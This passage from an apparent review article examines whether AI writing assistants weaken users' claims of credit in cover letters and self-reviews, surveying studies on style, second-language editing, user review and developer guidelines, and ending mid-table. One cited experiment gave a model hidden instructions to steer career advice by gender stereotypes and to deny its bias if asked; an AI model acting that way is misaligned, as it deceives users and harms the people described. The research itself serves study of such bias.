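The last row suggests one way applicants could lose agency. If an applicant asks "Maybe we could write this together?" and the letter then contains "we increased sales" for something the applicant did alone, the applicant loses credit because of how the request was phrased. Van Koevering and Field did not check for this. They varied the register of the request, not that of a draft to be edited, and they did not compare responses with any draft. Some users asked for a revision, but the results can't show whether the assistant kept their claims.

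### Mirroring, names and the model's internals

Van Koevering and Field concluded that mirroring the style of the request could not account for the differences in GPT-4's responses. They tested how well each property of a request predicted the same property of the response, and found that the request explained at most 34% of the variance in measures of complexity and 8% in measures of style.

That conclusion is too strong, because the requests covered many different tasks, which may account for most of the variance. A gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two equally large groups explains only about 2% of the variance, so mirroring that explains 8% could easily produce it. A second test asked whether hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives in the responses accounted for the differences in complexity. They explained only part of the differences, and only on a few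 measures. This is better evidence that the register also changes something else, but the test left out every other kind of wording.

Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task, but they rated the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. The models may therefore have responded partly to odd phrasing. GPT-4's instructions for the women-associated register also included using more pronouns, including "she" and "her". One request about a sailing instructor's cover letter gained a sentence about "her passion for the water", which added content and an explicit sign of gender.

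To compare style with an explicit cue, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with one of the ten most common women's or men's names. The names did not significantly affect complexity or the four kinds of wording, but the register again did. The researchers did not measure agency, so this doesn't show that names have no effect on agency claims.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the Llama model, which processes text in 28 successive layers. The probes identified the register of a request 98.8% of the time and the gender of the sign-off name 71.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both were most accurate at layer 5. When the researchers replaced a layer's activity with that from the matching request in the other register, the output changed most when the layer was an early one.

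Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use register as a proxy for gender. Their evidence is weak, because two kinds of information can occupy the same layer without being connected, and they themselves infer that register and gender are largely separate. The high accuracy for register is also unsurprising, since a program that counts hedges could probably identify it. A more direct test would train a probe on names alone and check whether it labels hedged requests as coming from women.

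### Second-language writers

*The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to studying editing, because its models revised finished drafts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 Max each polished 106 English argumentative essays about part-time jobs or a smoking ban. The writers were university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, all at an upper-intermediate level of English.

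| Markers per 1,000 words | Students' drafts | After editing, by model |
|---|---|---|
| "We", "you", "our" and similar | 17.16 | 1.92 to 4.55 |
| Boosters, such as "undoubtedly" | 9.26 | 4.91 to 8.59 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 7.97 | 3.98 to 8.68 |

The models removed roughly three-quarters or more of the words in the essays that address the reader or include the reader in a group. Gemini roughly halved the number of hedges, while DeepSeek made them slightly more common.

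Liu and Zhu's evidence about first-person opinions comes from excerpts, and they did not count "I" separately. One student wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant" and called smoking there irresponsible. GPT-4o's version removes the student's first-person voice and calls second-hand smoke a "universally acknowledged" health hazard. In another essay, Qwen changed "I am for" to the more forceful "I strongly advocate".

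The prompt probably caused some of these changes, because it asked for "elite American/British academic discourse", a style in which few writers address the reader as "you". Without essays by native speakers for comparison, we also can't tell whether the models treated second-language writers worse than others or edit every chatty essay this way, though the general fall in first-person pronouns suggests the latter. Opinions about smoking are not agency claims, so a model editing a self-review might cut "I think" but keep "I led".

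### Rewriting hides part of the author's identity

An edit can also remove cues to a writer's background. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their writing, then applied them to versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

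| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

Rewriting removed about a third of the classifiers' advantage over guessing when they predicted gender, and most of it when they predicted age. The text may have lost less demographic information than this suggests, because classifiers trained on human prose can miss usable signs that remain in AI prose, such as the signs of gender in the German résumés.

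The classifiers also predicted "male" too often for the rewritten texts. In the original texts, men used fewer words about social life and anxiety than women did, so an edit that cuts such words could make a text look more male without making the writer's claims stronger or changing who did what.

AI rewriting also makes a writer's native language harder to detect. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to recognize eight language backgrounds in academic abstracts, using labels estimated from authors' names and affiliations. Rewriting lowered the F1 score by 0.146 to 0.354, and the classifiers mislabeled many rewritten texts as American English. Among abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier recognized 56% of British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterward.

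Some applicants may welcome this, because the edited letter gives recruiters fewer clues to their background. But it doesn't protect them from the editing model, which has already read the original draft.

### Separating style from the strength of a claim

Framing fidelity depends on the draft. A model is faithful if it keeps the hedge in "I think I led most of the audit", but not if it adds the same hedge to "I led the audit". If one group hedges more in its drafts, even a perfectly faithful model will produce more hedged letters for that group. Comparing only the finished letters would wrongly attribute this difference to the model, when it was already in the drafts.

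Even if an assistant faithfully keeps a writer's hedges, readers may judge the writer less favorably for them. Kharchenko and colleagues had seven models rate hedged and confident versions of the same interview answers. The hedged versions averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28. The paper describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but they are about 20% lower than the confident ones. People may react similarly. In *Stereotyping in the digital age*, talks in a style more typical of women received fewer ratings of "persuasive" and "ingenious", whatever the speaker's gender. These results are about how readers judge a text, not how a model edits it.

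Comparing drafts with edits avoids blaming the model for hedges it only kept, but it isn't enough if tentative writers also make weaker claims. A claim to have led something can lose more strength than a claim to have helped. Suppose that 80% of the claims in direct drafts are strong, but only 40% of those in hedged drafts, and that a model downgrades them at these invented rates:

| | Strong claims | Weak claims | All claims |
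|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drafts | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Hedged drafts | 25% | 10% | 16% |

The model downgrades claims in hedged drafts more often at both levels of strength, but the overall downgrade rate for these drafts is lower because they contain fewer strong claims to weaken. The overall rates in the last column therefore give the wrong direction for the bias.

A study can avoid this by writing every claim in all four combinations:

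| | The writer led | The writer helped |
|---|---|---|
| Direct style | I led the audit. | I helped with the audit. |
| Tentative style | It may be worth mentioning that I led the audit. | It may be worth mentioning that I helped with the audit. |

The hedge here is about whether the audit is worth mentioning, not about the writer's role. "I sort of led the audit" would change the claim as well as the style. For the same reason, a test of "we" could use "We had a hard year, and I led the audit" but not "We led the audit". A test of second-language style could drop an article, as in "I led audit of three clinics".

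Automatic rewriting can easily change a request's meaning along with its style. In one of Van Koevering and Field's examples, a student's statement about getting "most of mine correct" became "sort of did most of my homework correctly". If a model then described the student's work more weakly, the cause would be the request's altered meaning, not a style associated with women.

*Style over Substance?* tested AI reviewers by varying native or non-native style separately from confident or tentative wording. For each of 126 research papers, a model wrote all four combinations, under instructions not to change the scientific claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the non-native, confident version a higher score than the native, tentative one for 24% of papers, and a lower score for 4%. Without all four combinations, a penalty for tentative wording could have been mistaken for a penalty for non-native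 English. The separation was imperfect. Across the full set of 504 papers, an automatic check of factual consistency gave tentative rewrites 0.895 and confident ones 0.965, although part of that gap came from the hedges themselves.

For self-descriptions, the model would edit all four versions of each draft under the same request, and graders would compare each edited claim with its original. Repeating the edits with a tentative request and a direct one would show whether the wording of the request matters separately from the style of the draft.

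## Whether writers notice and restore their claims

A downgrade affects a job application only if the writer leaves it in. Writers are the best placed to catch one when rereading the edit because they know what they did. Researchers could test how often they do by planting downgrades in edits of people's own self-descriptions and counting how many the writers reverse, but nobody seems to have done this. The available studies measure how much people change AI text before accepting it, whether they notice its influence, and which interfaces make them more selective.

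### How much writers change

Most people change very little of what an AI writes for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or a numerical rating of agreement. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers left it unchanged in 77% of cases, and most of their edits were minor.

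The writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But when readers who didn't know where the texts came from read the AI versions, they rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on 100-point scales. The writers who had sounded least confident seemed about 18 points more confident, while those who already sounded confident gained about 3.

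Writers may have welcomed sounding more confident, which is the opposite of a downgrade. But most said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, and they left that change in too. People might read a real job application more carefully than a survey paragraph. They also know their careers better than they know how extreme they sound, so they may spot a missing achievement more easily than a shift in tone.

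Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied people with a stronger reason to edit. Their 81 participants chose six kinds of text in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of these texts alone from their own list of details. For the others, they listed details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft.

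The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognize authors. By this measure, editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations toward the participant's own unassisted writing. The drafts moved more toward the participant's style than toward other people's. The edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participant's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled anything the participant had written alone.

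The participants did not seem to notice this. They rated their edited drafts as representative of their style to the same degree as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of the AI-assisted texts correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). Afterward, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style mattered.

Flaws in the measure may partly explain this result. It compared each edited draft with texts of a different kind (for example, vows with an apology), and it may respond to habits that people don't consider part of their style. The experiment also tested voice, which a writer can lose without losing any claim of agency. Participants had no full draft of their own to return to.

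Many of the participants' edits changed individual words or punctuation, such as replacing "assistance" with "help" or removing dashes. But participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". People evidently check AI text for errors, but an understated description of their role is harder to catch this way, because "I helped with the project" is true of someone who led it.

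### Feeling in control of the text

Writers' sense of control is a poor guide to whether the text keeps their claims. In an early experiment with GPT-4, reported in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) had 738 people in the US write an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggested continuations as they typed, in either a self-assured style ("I have consistently met and exceeded my performance objectives") or a hesitant one ("well, perhaps a slight adjustment").

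Assertiveness ratings by three annotators showed that the style of the suggestions carried over into the finished emails. Yet people who received hesitant suggestions felt more in control. Among men, 73% of those who received hesitant suggestions reported a lot or a great deal of control over the final message, compared with 60% of those who received self-assured ones. Among women and non-binary participants, the figures were 80% and 71%. People who received hesitant suggestions were also more likely to say that the message was theirs and sounded like them.

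One reason may be that they used less of its text. The hesitant assistant supplied 45% of the characters in the average email, and the self-assured one 55%. Rejecting more suggestions probably made people feel in charge, but the suggestions they kept still affected the tone. Kadoma and colleagues had expected the two styles to affect women and men differently, but found no significant gender difference in control or ownership. Asking for a promotion is similar to writing a self-review, although these writers had no finished draft that the assistant could weaken.

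In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), 19 people watched replays of their own writing sessions with an assistant whose suggestions favored one opinion. They described a strong sense of control, even though they had accepted suggestions that introduced new topics and framings into their texts.

Writers who notice a change may not reverse it, either. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who had a model produce much of their text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. An applicant might similarly notice that a cover letter sounds unlike them, decide that it reads well, and send it without checking whether each claim has changed.

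### A biased assistant and the people students described

Of these experiments, only *Contaminated Collaboration* measured agency in texts people finished themselves. In a supervised lab, 123 university students each read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Each biography described two agentic experiences, such as winning the presidency of a debate club, and two communal ones, such as tutoring first-year students.

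The students wrote with no AI, with a neutral version of Llama 3.3, or with a deliberately biased one. The two versions differed only in the system prompt, which contained instructions the students could not see. The biased prompt described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. It also told the model to deny being biased if asked. Students who used AI had to send the model at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

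The table shows the average share of sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labeled agentic. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Assistance | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

The biased model widened the gender gap by making essays about women less agentic. In a 20-sentence essay about a woman, about 10 sentences would be agentic with the biased model, compared with about 13 with the neutral model or no AI. Both differences were statistically significant. Essays about men did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so there is no sign that the biased model made them more agentic.

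The model's choice of careers also carried over into the essays. With the biased model, 70% of the essays about women recommended an occupation in which most workers are women, such as teaching or social work, compared with 15% with the neutral model.

Only about half of the model's bias seems to have reached the students' essays. When the researchers had the model write career plans by itself, the biased prompt lowered the agency score for women by 0.303 compared with the neutral prompt (from 0.591 to 0.288). In the students' essays, the difference was 0.163. This doesn't show that the students noticed the bias and corrected it, because they may simply have written some of the sentences without the model's help.

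None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They also rated the AI's influence on their writing slightly lower than the students who used the neutral model did (3.9 against 4.1 out of 5). The question about unusual suggestions was optional, so some students may have noticed something and not mentioned it. But each student wrote about only one person, and praising a tutor's warmth is not unusual. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares essays about men with essays about women. A person who asks an assistant to edit one cover letter can't make that comparison, but they can compare the edited letter with their own draft.

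The experiment is limited as evidence about self-descriptions. The students wrote about a stranger they knew only from a few sentences, and they lost nothing if the essay undersold that person. Someone describing their own career knows more about it and has more reason to object to being undersold. The bias was also much cruder than any a developer would be likely to build into a writing assistant on purpose.

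The neutral model also had special instructions. It was told not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs based on gender, and to rely only on the person's experiences, skills and interests. The experiment didn't include a model without either set of instructions, so it can't show how a standard chatbot would have affected the essays, or whether the instruction against stereotypes made any difference.

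The small gap with the neutral model is also weak evidence that such an assistant reduces stereotyping. Women's scores were almost the same with the neutral model as with no AI. The gap was smaller mainly because men's scores were lower, and that difference could be due to chance. With only about 20 essays per group, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The 95% confidence interval for the gap with the neutral model runs from −0.054 to 0.122, which includes the gap in the essays written without AI.

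### Confidence after an AI revision

Writers who doubt themselves may be slower to reject an edit that makes them sound less important. In the Chinese experiment by Koch and colleagues, participants' confidence about a coming test fell by about a quarter of a question after they revised with a chatbot. The fall was significant at the 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for scores on an earlier test. After the second test, the AI group's guesses about their scores were again about a quarter of a question lower than the control group's, although AI access had no significant effect on their actual scores.

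The drop did not clearly extend to how people presented themselves to the employer. When participants rated their agreement with "I will perform well on the second test", the AI group's answers were about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The estimated fall in confidence from AI revision was 0.14 questions for men and 0.36 for women. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 questions worse for women to 0.3 better, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

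Confidence fell even though the chatbot had made the texts more positive. This is surprising because people in the control group with more positive texts also rated themselves higher. Koch and colleagues suggest that writers may treat the chatbot's version as an outside judgment, or feel that they depended on its help, and so trust their own abilities less, but they did not test either explanation. Alternatively, participants may have recognized the added praise as exaggerated and thought more soberly about the test. If so, they noticed the exaggeration but left it in their final texts.

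None of this shows that lower confidence makes people accept weakened claims. To test this, researchers would have to measure writers' confidence and then see which weakened claims they restored.

### Interfaces that help writers review an edit

The simplest aid is to show writers what changed. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes an early example, InkSync, an editor that strikes out the old words in red, shows the new ones in green, and lets the writer accept or dismiss each edit. In a test where 52 people customized sales emails, users of a chat assistant with these visible edits rated their control at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for a chat assistant that only replied in text. They also rated the visible edits much easier to work into the email (4.3 against 3.2). These ratings measure convenience, and people can find an editor convenient without catching its mistakes.

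InkSync also warns writers when an edit adds new information. GPT-4 classified the edits, and its labels matched a manual check in 195 of 200 cases. These warnings could catch an inflated claim like "a transformation of patient care across the clinic". They would probably miss a change from "led" to "helped", as would a fact-checker who starts from the edited text.

Writers may not read changes even when they are visible. Participants in *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of an editor for long documents, said highlighting helped them compare versions. Many also said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the editor asked them to confirm each change. Highlighting is probably least useful when a model has reworded every sentence, because one weakened verb is hard to find among dozens of harmless changes. Kaliutau found this kind of failure in model judges but did not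 test human readers.

Keeping edits local may help with that problem. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared an ordinary chat assistant with one that attached each comment to a particular passage. The chat assistant often changed text around the passage that needed work, and one participant complained that it "just did a mass edit". Attached comments led to more focused revisions, and another participant said the small steps made them think about which changes they wanted. Writers can review changes this way only if the model proposes edits they can accept or reject separately.

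However, having writers approve each suggestion separately may do little by itself. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal in *Think Before You Accept*. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. One group could accept all the suggestions at once, a second had to accept or reject each one, and a third also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

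| What the student had to do | Accepted all eight suggestions | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all, some or none | 32.3% | not available | not available |
| Decide on each one | 30.8% | 65% | 81% |
| Decide on each one and give a reason | 15.6% | 41% | 86% |

Two figures are missing because a technical error prevented students in the first group from selecting several suggestions. Their choice between all, some and none was still valid, and about as many students accepted everything with one click as with eight. Having to give reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points but did not reduce acceptance of sound ones.

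Even so, students who gave reasons accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, often with a comment as vague as "worth adding". Some probably didn't know enough to recognize an invented theory. People reviewing their own résumés know what they did, so writing reasons might work better against downgrades. But a downgrade may be harder to notice, because it can be part of an edit that improves the sentence, while the flawed suggestions proposed visible additions or changes to the argument.

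A warning takes less effort than a written reason, but it may not work. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to change how a text comes across, for example by making political opinions seem more extreme. The writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. It had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. The warning described a general tendency, not a change to a particular sentence, so a message such as "this edit removes your claim that you led the project" might work better.

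Written reasons also take time. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the students who did not accept everything took a median of about two minutes to make the eight decisions without reasons and five minutes with them. At the slower rate, reviewing 30 small edits to a cover letter would take almost 20 minutes.

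## When softening a claim is justified

Most writers change little of what an AI editor gives them, so its default edits usually end up in the application. Developers therefore have to decide what a faithful editor should aim for. Researchers have to decide this too, because a downgrade rate includes every weakened claim, including any that should have been weakened.

Assertive wording may hurt the writer, the draft may overstate what the writer did, and some people want to sound softer. These are serious objections to the simplest goal for a writing assistant, which is to keep every claim as strong as it was in the draft unless the writer asks for something else.

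### Assertive wording can cost the writer

The risk from assertive wording is best documented for women. *Covering in Cover Letters* (He and Kang, 2021) reviews earlier research in which people liked women less for acting assertively or without warmth, and were less willing to hire or promote them. If hiring managers react this way to "I led the audit", a writing assistant that changes it to "I helped with the audit" may improve a woman's chances.

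In their own studies of applications, He and Kang used published word lists to count feminine words, such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and masculine words, such as "ambitious" and "assertive".

| Material | Women with fewer feminine words | Men with fewer feminine words |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters from 257 online workers | Less likely to report getting the job | No clear difference |
| 1,215 applications to a Canadian MBA program | Less likely to get an interview | More likely to get an interview |
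| Student cover letters rated by 360 people with hiring experience | Less hireable (4.15 against 4.63 out of 7) | No clear difference |

The MBA applicants described themselves in three to five words. Each additional feminine word was associated with 69% higher odds of an interview for women and 33% lower odds for men.

The results for the online workers and the MBA applicants are only correlations, and He and Kang had no data on the MBA applicants' work experience. The rating study was an experiment, but it used only two to five letters for each combination of job, gender and wording. The letters also differed in content, so the raters may have responded to something other than the feminine words. All the jobs were assistant positions, where employers may value warmth in any applicant.

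Even at face value, these results concern leaving out warmth, not claiming leadership. Among the MBA applicants, the link between masculine words and interviews did not differ significantly between women and men. In the rating study, the amount of feminine language changed how communal the applicants seemed but not how agentic. If employers penalize a lack of warmth, it might be better to add something true, as in "I led the audit and trained two new colleagues", than to weaken "I led the audit". He and Kang did not test such edits.

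Even if assertive claims do carry a penalty, the writer may prefer to take the risk. Someone applying to run a department may not want to work for an employer who dislikes hearing that she has run one before. She may also know that this employer wants assertive people, while the editor knows at most how employers react on average. Weak claims carry a risk too, since employers in Exley and Kessler's experiments were less likely to hire people who rated themselves lower.

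Writers may also have considered the risk when they chose their wording. He and Kang asked 402 students to adapt their own cover letters to a job posting. Women used fewer feminine words for an information technology job, which they expected to attract mostly men, than for an administrative one (1.31% of the text against 1.56%). The difference came partly from women's expectation of discrimination. The rating study suggests that this strategy can backfire, which is a good reason to tell writers about the risk but not to reverse their choice without telling them.

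Softening claims according to the writer's group is even worse. An editor that followed the MBA results would add feminine words to women's drafts and remove them from men's. A woman and a man with identical drafts would get different edits without knowing it. If the editor also softened women's claims, employers would read about more women who "helped" and fewer who "led", which could reinforce the stereotype behind the penalty. He and Kang argue that women should not have to manage employers' biases and suggest changes to hiring, such as anonymous applications.

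### The draft may overstate the claim

An employer relies on a cover letter being true but isn't part of the conversation between the writer and the assistant. Polishing a false claim makes it more persuasive. Exaggeration can also hurt the writer, such as when a former manager contradicts it in a reference. A conscientious human editor who knew a claim was too strong would do more than fix its grammar.

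But the editor rarely knows. "I led the audit" looks the same whether or not it is true, and the assistant usually has only the draft. Suppose that 100 drafts each contain a claim to have led something, and that ten of these claims are overstated. An assistant that can somehow recognize eight of the ten, and that wrongly suspects only 10% of the true claims, will suspect 17 claims in total:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 8 + 9 = 17$$

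If the assistant softens all 17 claims, it corrects eight and makes the other nine less accurate. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how well the assistant would do, because a claim's wording is weak evidence of whether it is true.

The assistant can ask about a claim instead of softening it. A question such as "Did you lead the whole audit, or the stock count?" takes an honest writer a few seconds to answer, and it lets someone who exaggerated carelessly correct the claim. It won't stop a determined liar, but neither will softening, because a liar who notices the change can reverse it. Employers have better ways to catch false claims, including interviews and references.

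Sometimes the assistant has evidence against a claim. A writer who claims to have led an audit may have attached a résumé with the phrase "co-led the audit", or mentioned earlier in the conversation that a colleague was in charge. The assistant should then point out the contradiction but not choose between the two versions, because the résumé or the earlier remark could be wrong.

### Some writers want a softer tone

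Several women interviewed for Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025) use AI to adjust how they sound at work. Angela Tran, who works in public relations, runs emails through AI to avoid seeming "too pushy". The consultant Jennifer Borchardt wants to sound more "conciliatory" but also more confident, and reports faster and more positive replies. Susannah Shattuck, a head of product, has Claude revise counteroffers to vendors and finds it usually pushes her to negotiate harder.

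These are a few anecdotes about emails and negotiations, not self-descriptions, but they show that women in similar kinds of work can want opposite changes. An editor therefore can't infer the desired tone from the writer's gender. Softening a message for Tran follows her instruction, while the same change for Shattuck would defeat the purpose of her request.

A request for a softer tone is also not necessarily a request to give up credit. Suppose that a self-review contains this sentence:

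> I fixed the mess in the billing system, and nobody else lifted a finger.

If the writer asks for something less abrasive, the assistant could offer:

> I took on the problems in the billing system and resolved them on my own.

A revision can remove a complaint about colleagues and still say that the writer did all the work. "I helped resolve some problems in the billing system" is also softer, but it gives away most of the credit. A writer who asks to "sound more modest" could mean either the tone or the claims. The assistant can soften the tone first, then ask whether to weaken the claims as well.

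Alice Chan, a marketing professional whom Axios also interviewed, writes her own messages and then asks ChatGPT how readers might receive them. This warns her about tone and leaves the wording up to her. This approach would suit a woman who wants to know about the penalty for seeming cold but doesn't want an editor to change her wording to avoid it.

### What writing help does for applicants

If AI editing helped applicants partly by softening their claims, fewer applicants would be hired when an editor kept those claims at their original strength. The experiments on writing help and hiring don't test this directly, but they give little reason to expect it.

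*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labor market. Jobseekers who were offered algorithmic help with their résumés were 8% more likely to find work. The increase is relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 would have found work without the help, about 54 would have done so with it. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired.

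They explain the result with a model in which good writing makes an applicant's ability easier to see but is not itself a sign of ability. If that is right, an edit that blurs who led a project reduces this benefit by making the applicant's ability harder to see. But the experiment tested writing assistance as a whole and did not measure agency. The tool was also more limited than a current chatbot. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, compares it to Grammarly and notes that such tools edit text, whereas language models can write it.

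Abbas Nejad and colleagues gave 137 students at two Dutch universities about an hour to write a cover letter for a real entry-level job description from one of four multinational companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

| Part of the letter | Effect of ChatGPT access, in standard deviations | Significant at the 5% level? |
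|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | +0.22 | No (only at 10%) |
| Introduction | +0.25 | Yes |
| Experience | +0.08 | No |
| Motivation | +0.15 | No |
| Closing | +0.28 | Yes |

ChatGPT improved the most standardized parts of the letter, but the students' chances of an interview did not clearly rise. Most agency claims would appear in the experience section, where the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's effect runs from about −0.14 to +0.29. ChatGPT could therefore have made these sections slightly worse or moderately better. The students were also writing new letters, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT weakened claims they had already drafted.

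In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters grade some of the same letters. Telling recruiters which letters involved AI made no difference on average. However, the recruiters who were told gave higher grades to strong letters written without AI, and were more likely to want to interview the applicants. A letter that looks machine-written may therefore hurt a good applicant's chances, even if every claim in it is intact.

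Inflating claims by default is no safer than softening them. Using a mathematical model based on their experiments, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-written letters could make hiring up to 6% less efficient. In the model, weaker applicants' letters improve the most, so employers trust all letters less and choose worse matches. Softening could also make letters less informative, because "helped" would then describe some people who led as well as those who helped.

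### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Neither document has a rule about agency claims, but both cover editing more generally.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that a model transforming a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond what the user or developer requested. In a chat, the model may point out that other changes are needed. In OpenAI's example, a short program for finding the smallest number in a list has a bug that makes it return zero whenever all the numbers are positive. A developer asks the model to add type labels and return only the code. The model should add the labels and leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should do the same but tell the user about the bug.

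If a model shouldn't silently fix a visible bug in a program, it has even less reason to silently weaken a claim in someone's self-description. A reader can find the bug in the code but can't tell from a cover letter who led an audit, so the claim may be true.

The document also has a fairness rule that is relevant to softening one group's claims more than another's. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to grade the same mathematical proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and the model should give both the same score. The example is about grading, but weakening Maria's claims while keeping Mike's would violate the same principle.

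*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for Claude, similarly says that a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want "substantive edits to content". A model fixing one bug should point out others but not necessarily fix them. It can voice concerns about a user's choice but should respect it, and it should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

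These rules protect agency claims only if the model treats a claim's strength as part of its content. Changing "led" to "helped" replaces a single word, so a model could easily treat it as a style edit. A vague request such as "make this better" could also seem to permit the change.

Both companies also want their models to consider users' long-term interests, but neither approach supports softening a claim for the writer's own good without telling them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has been saving for a house asks for a resignation letter, and the model openly raises the conflict before drafting anything. OpenAI wants the model to respect the user's decision afterward. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to care about users' well-being "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

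OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, but the change summaries in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention text editing. The published rules are also goals rather than descriptions of how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

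### A rule for three cases

These arguments support keeping the writer's claims by default, while allowing questions and requests. The rule below is consistent with both companies' guidance but more specific.

| Case | When it applies | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The writer wants clearer or more polished text, and nothing specific casts doubt on the claim. | Preserves who did what, how much they did and how certain the draft is about it. |
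| Keep and flag | Something in the draft or conversation contradicts the claim or makes it unclear. | Preserves the claim and asks the writer about it. |
| Change on request | The writer asks for a weaker or stronger claim. | Changes only the claims that the request covers, and lists the changes. |

An assistant needs a specific reason to flag a claim, such as two documents that disagree. The impression that the writer sounds boastful is not enough, because a model might form it more often about some groups than others. Researchers can check for this by giving the model pairs of texts that differ only in the writer's name and counting the flags for each name. The wording of a flag also matters. "You may want to tone this down" could lead an unsure writer to abandon a true claim, while "Your résumé says you co-led the audit, but this draft says you led it. Which is right?" invites the writer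 to correct whichever document is wrong.

Some products insert the edited text straight into a form, so the editor can't ask a question. In that case, it should leave the claim unchanged, just as OpenAI's model leaves the bug in the program when the developer wants only code.

Requests to shorten a text are harder to handle because the assistant has to remove something. If a writer asks it to halve the length of their biography, it can cut background and repetition first. If it still has to cut a claim of agency, it should tell the writer which one so that they can choose a different cut.

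An assistant asked to make a self-description more confident may change "I was in charge of the audit" to "I led the audit", but it may not invent qualifications. Nor may it change "helped" to "led" unless the writer confirms having led the work. The assistant usually has no evidence of who led the work, but if the writer has already said that someone else did, it should offer the strongest wording that is still true.

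The rule also determines what a study should count as an error. If the writer didn't ask for a weaker claim, weakening it is an error, even if the writer later agrees that the draft claimed too much, because the editor should have asked first. If the writer did ask, it is an error to leave the claim unchanged or to weaken other claims along with it. A test needs both kinds of request, since otherwise a model that ignored every request for a weaker claim could get a perfect score.

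## Prompts and checks that keep claims intact

A writer or a product developer can try to protect agency claims without changing the model. The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most elaborate is to check every claim in the edit against the draft. Nobody appears to have measured how well any of these methods prevents downgrades in self-descriptions. The available tests measured two related problems, bias between groups and invented content in résumés.

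### Asking for fairness

Wan and Chang tried ending every prompt in their benchmark with an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". The table gives the overall bias score, which averages the scores for gender, race and the two combined. Lower scores mean smaller differences between groups.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
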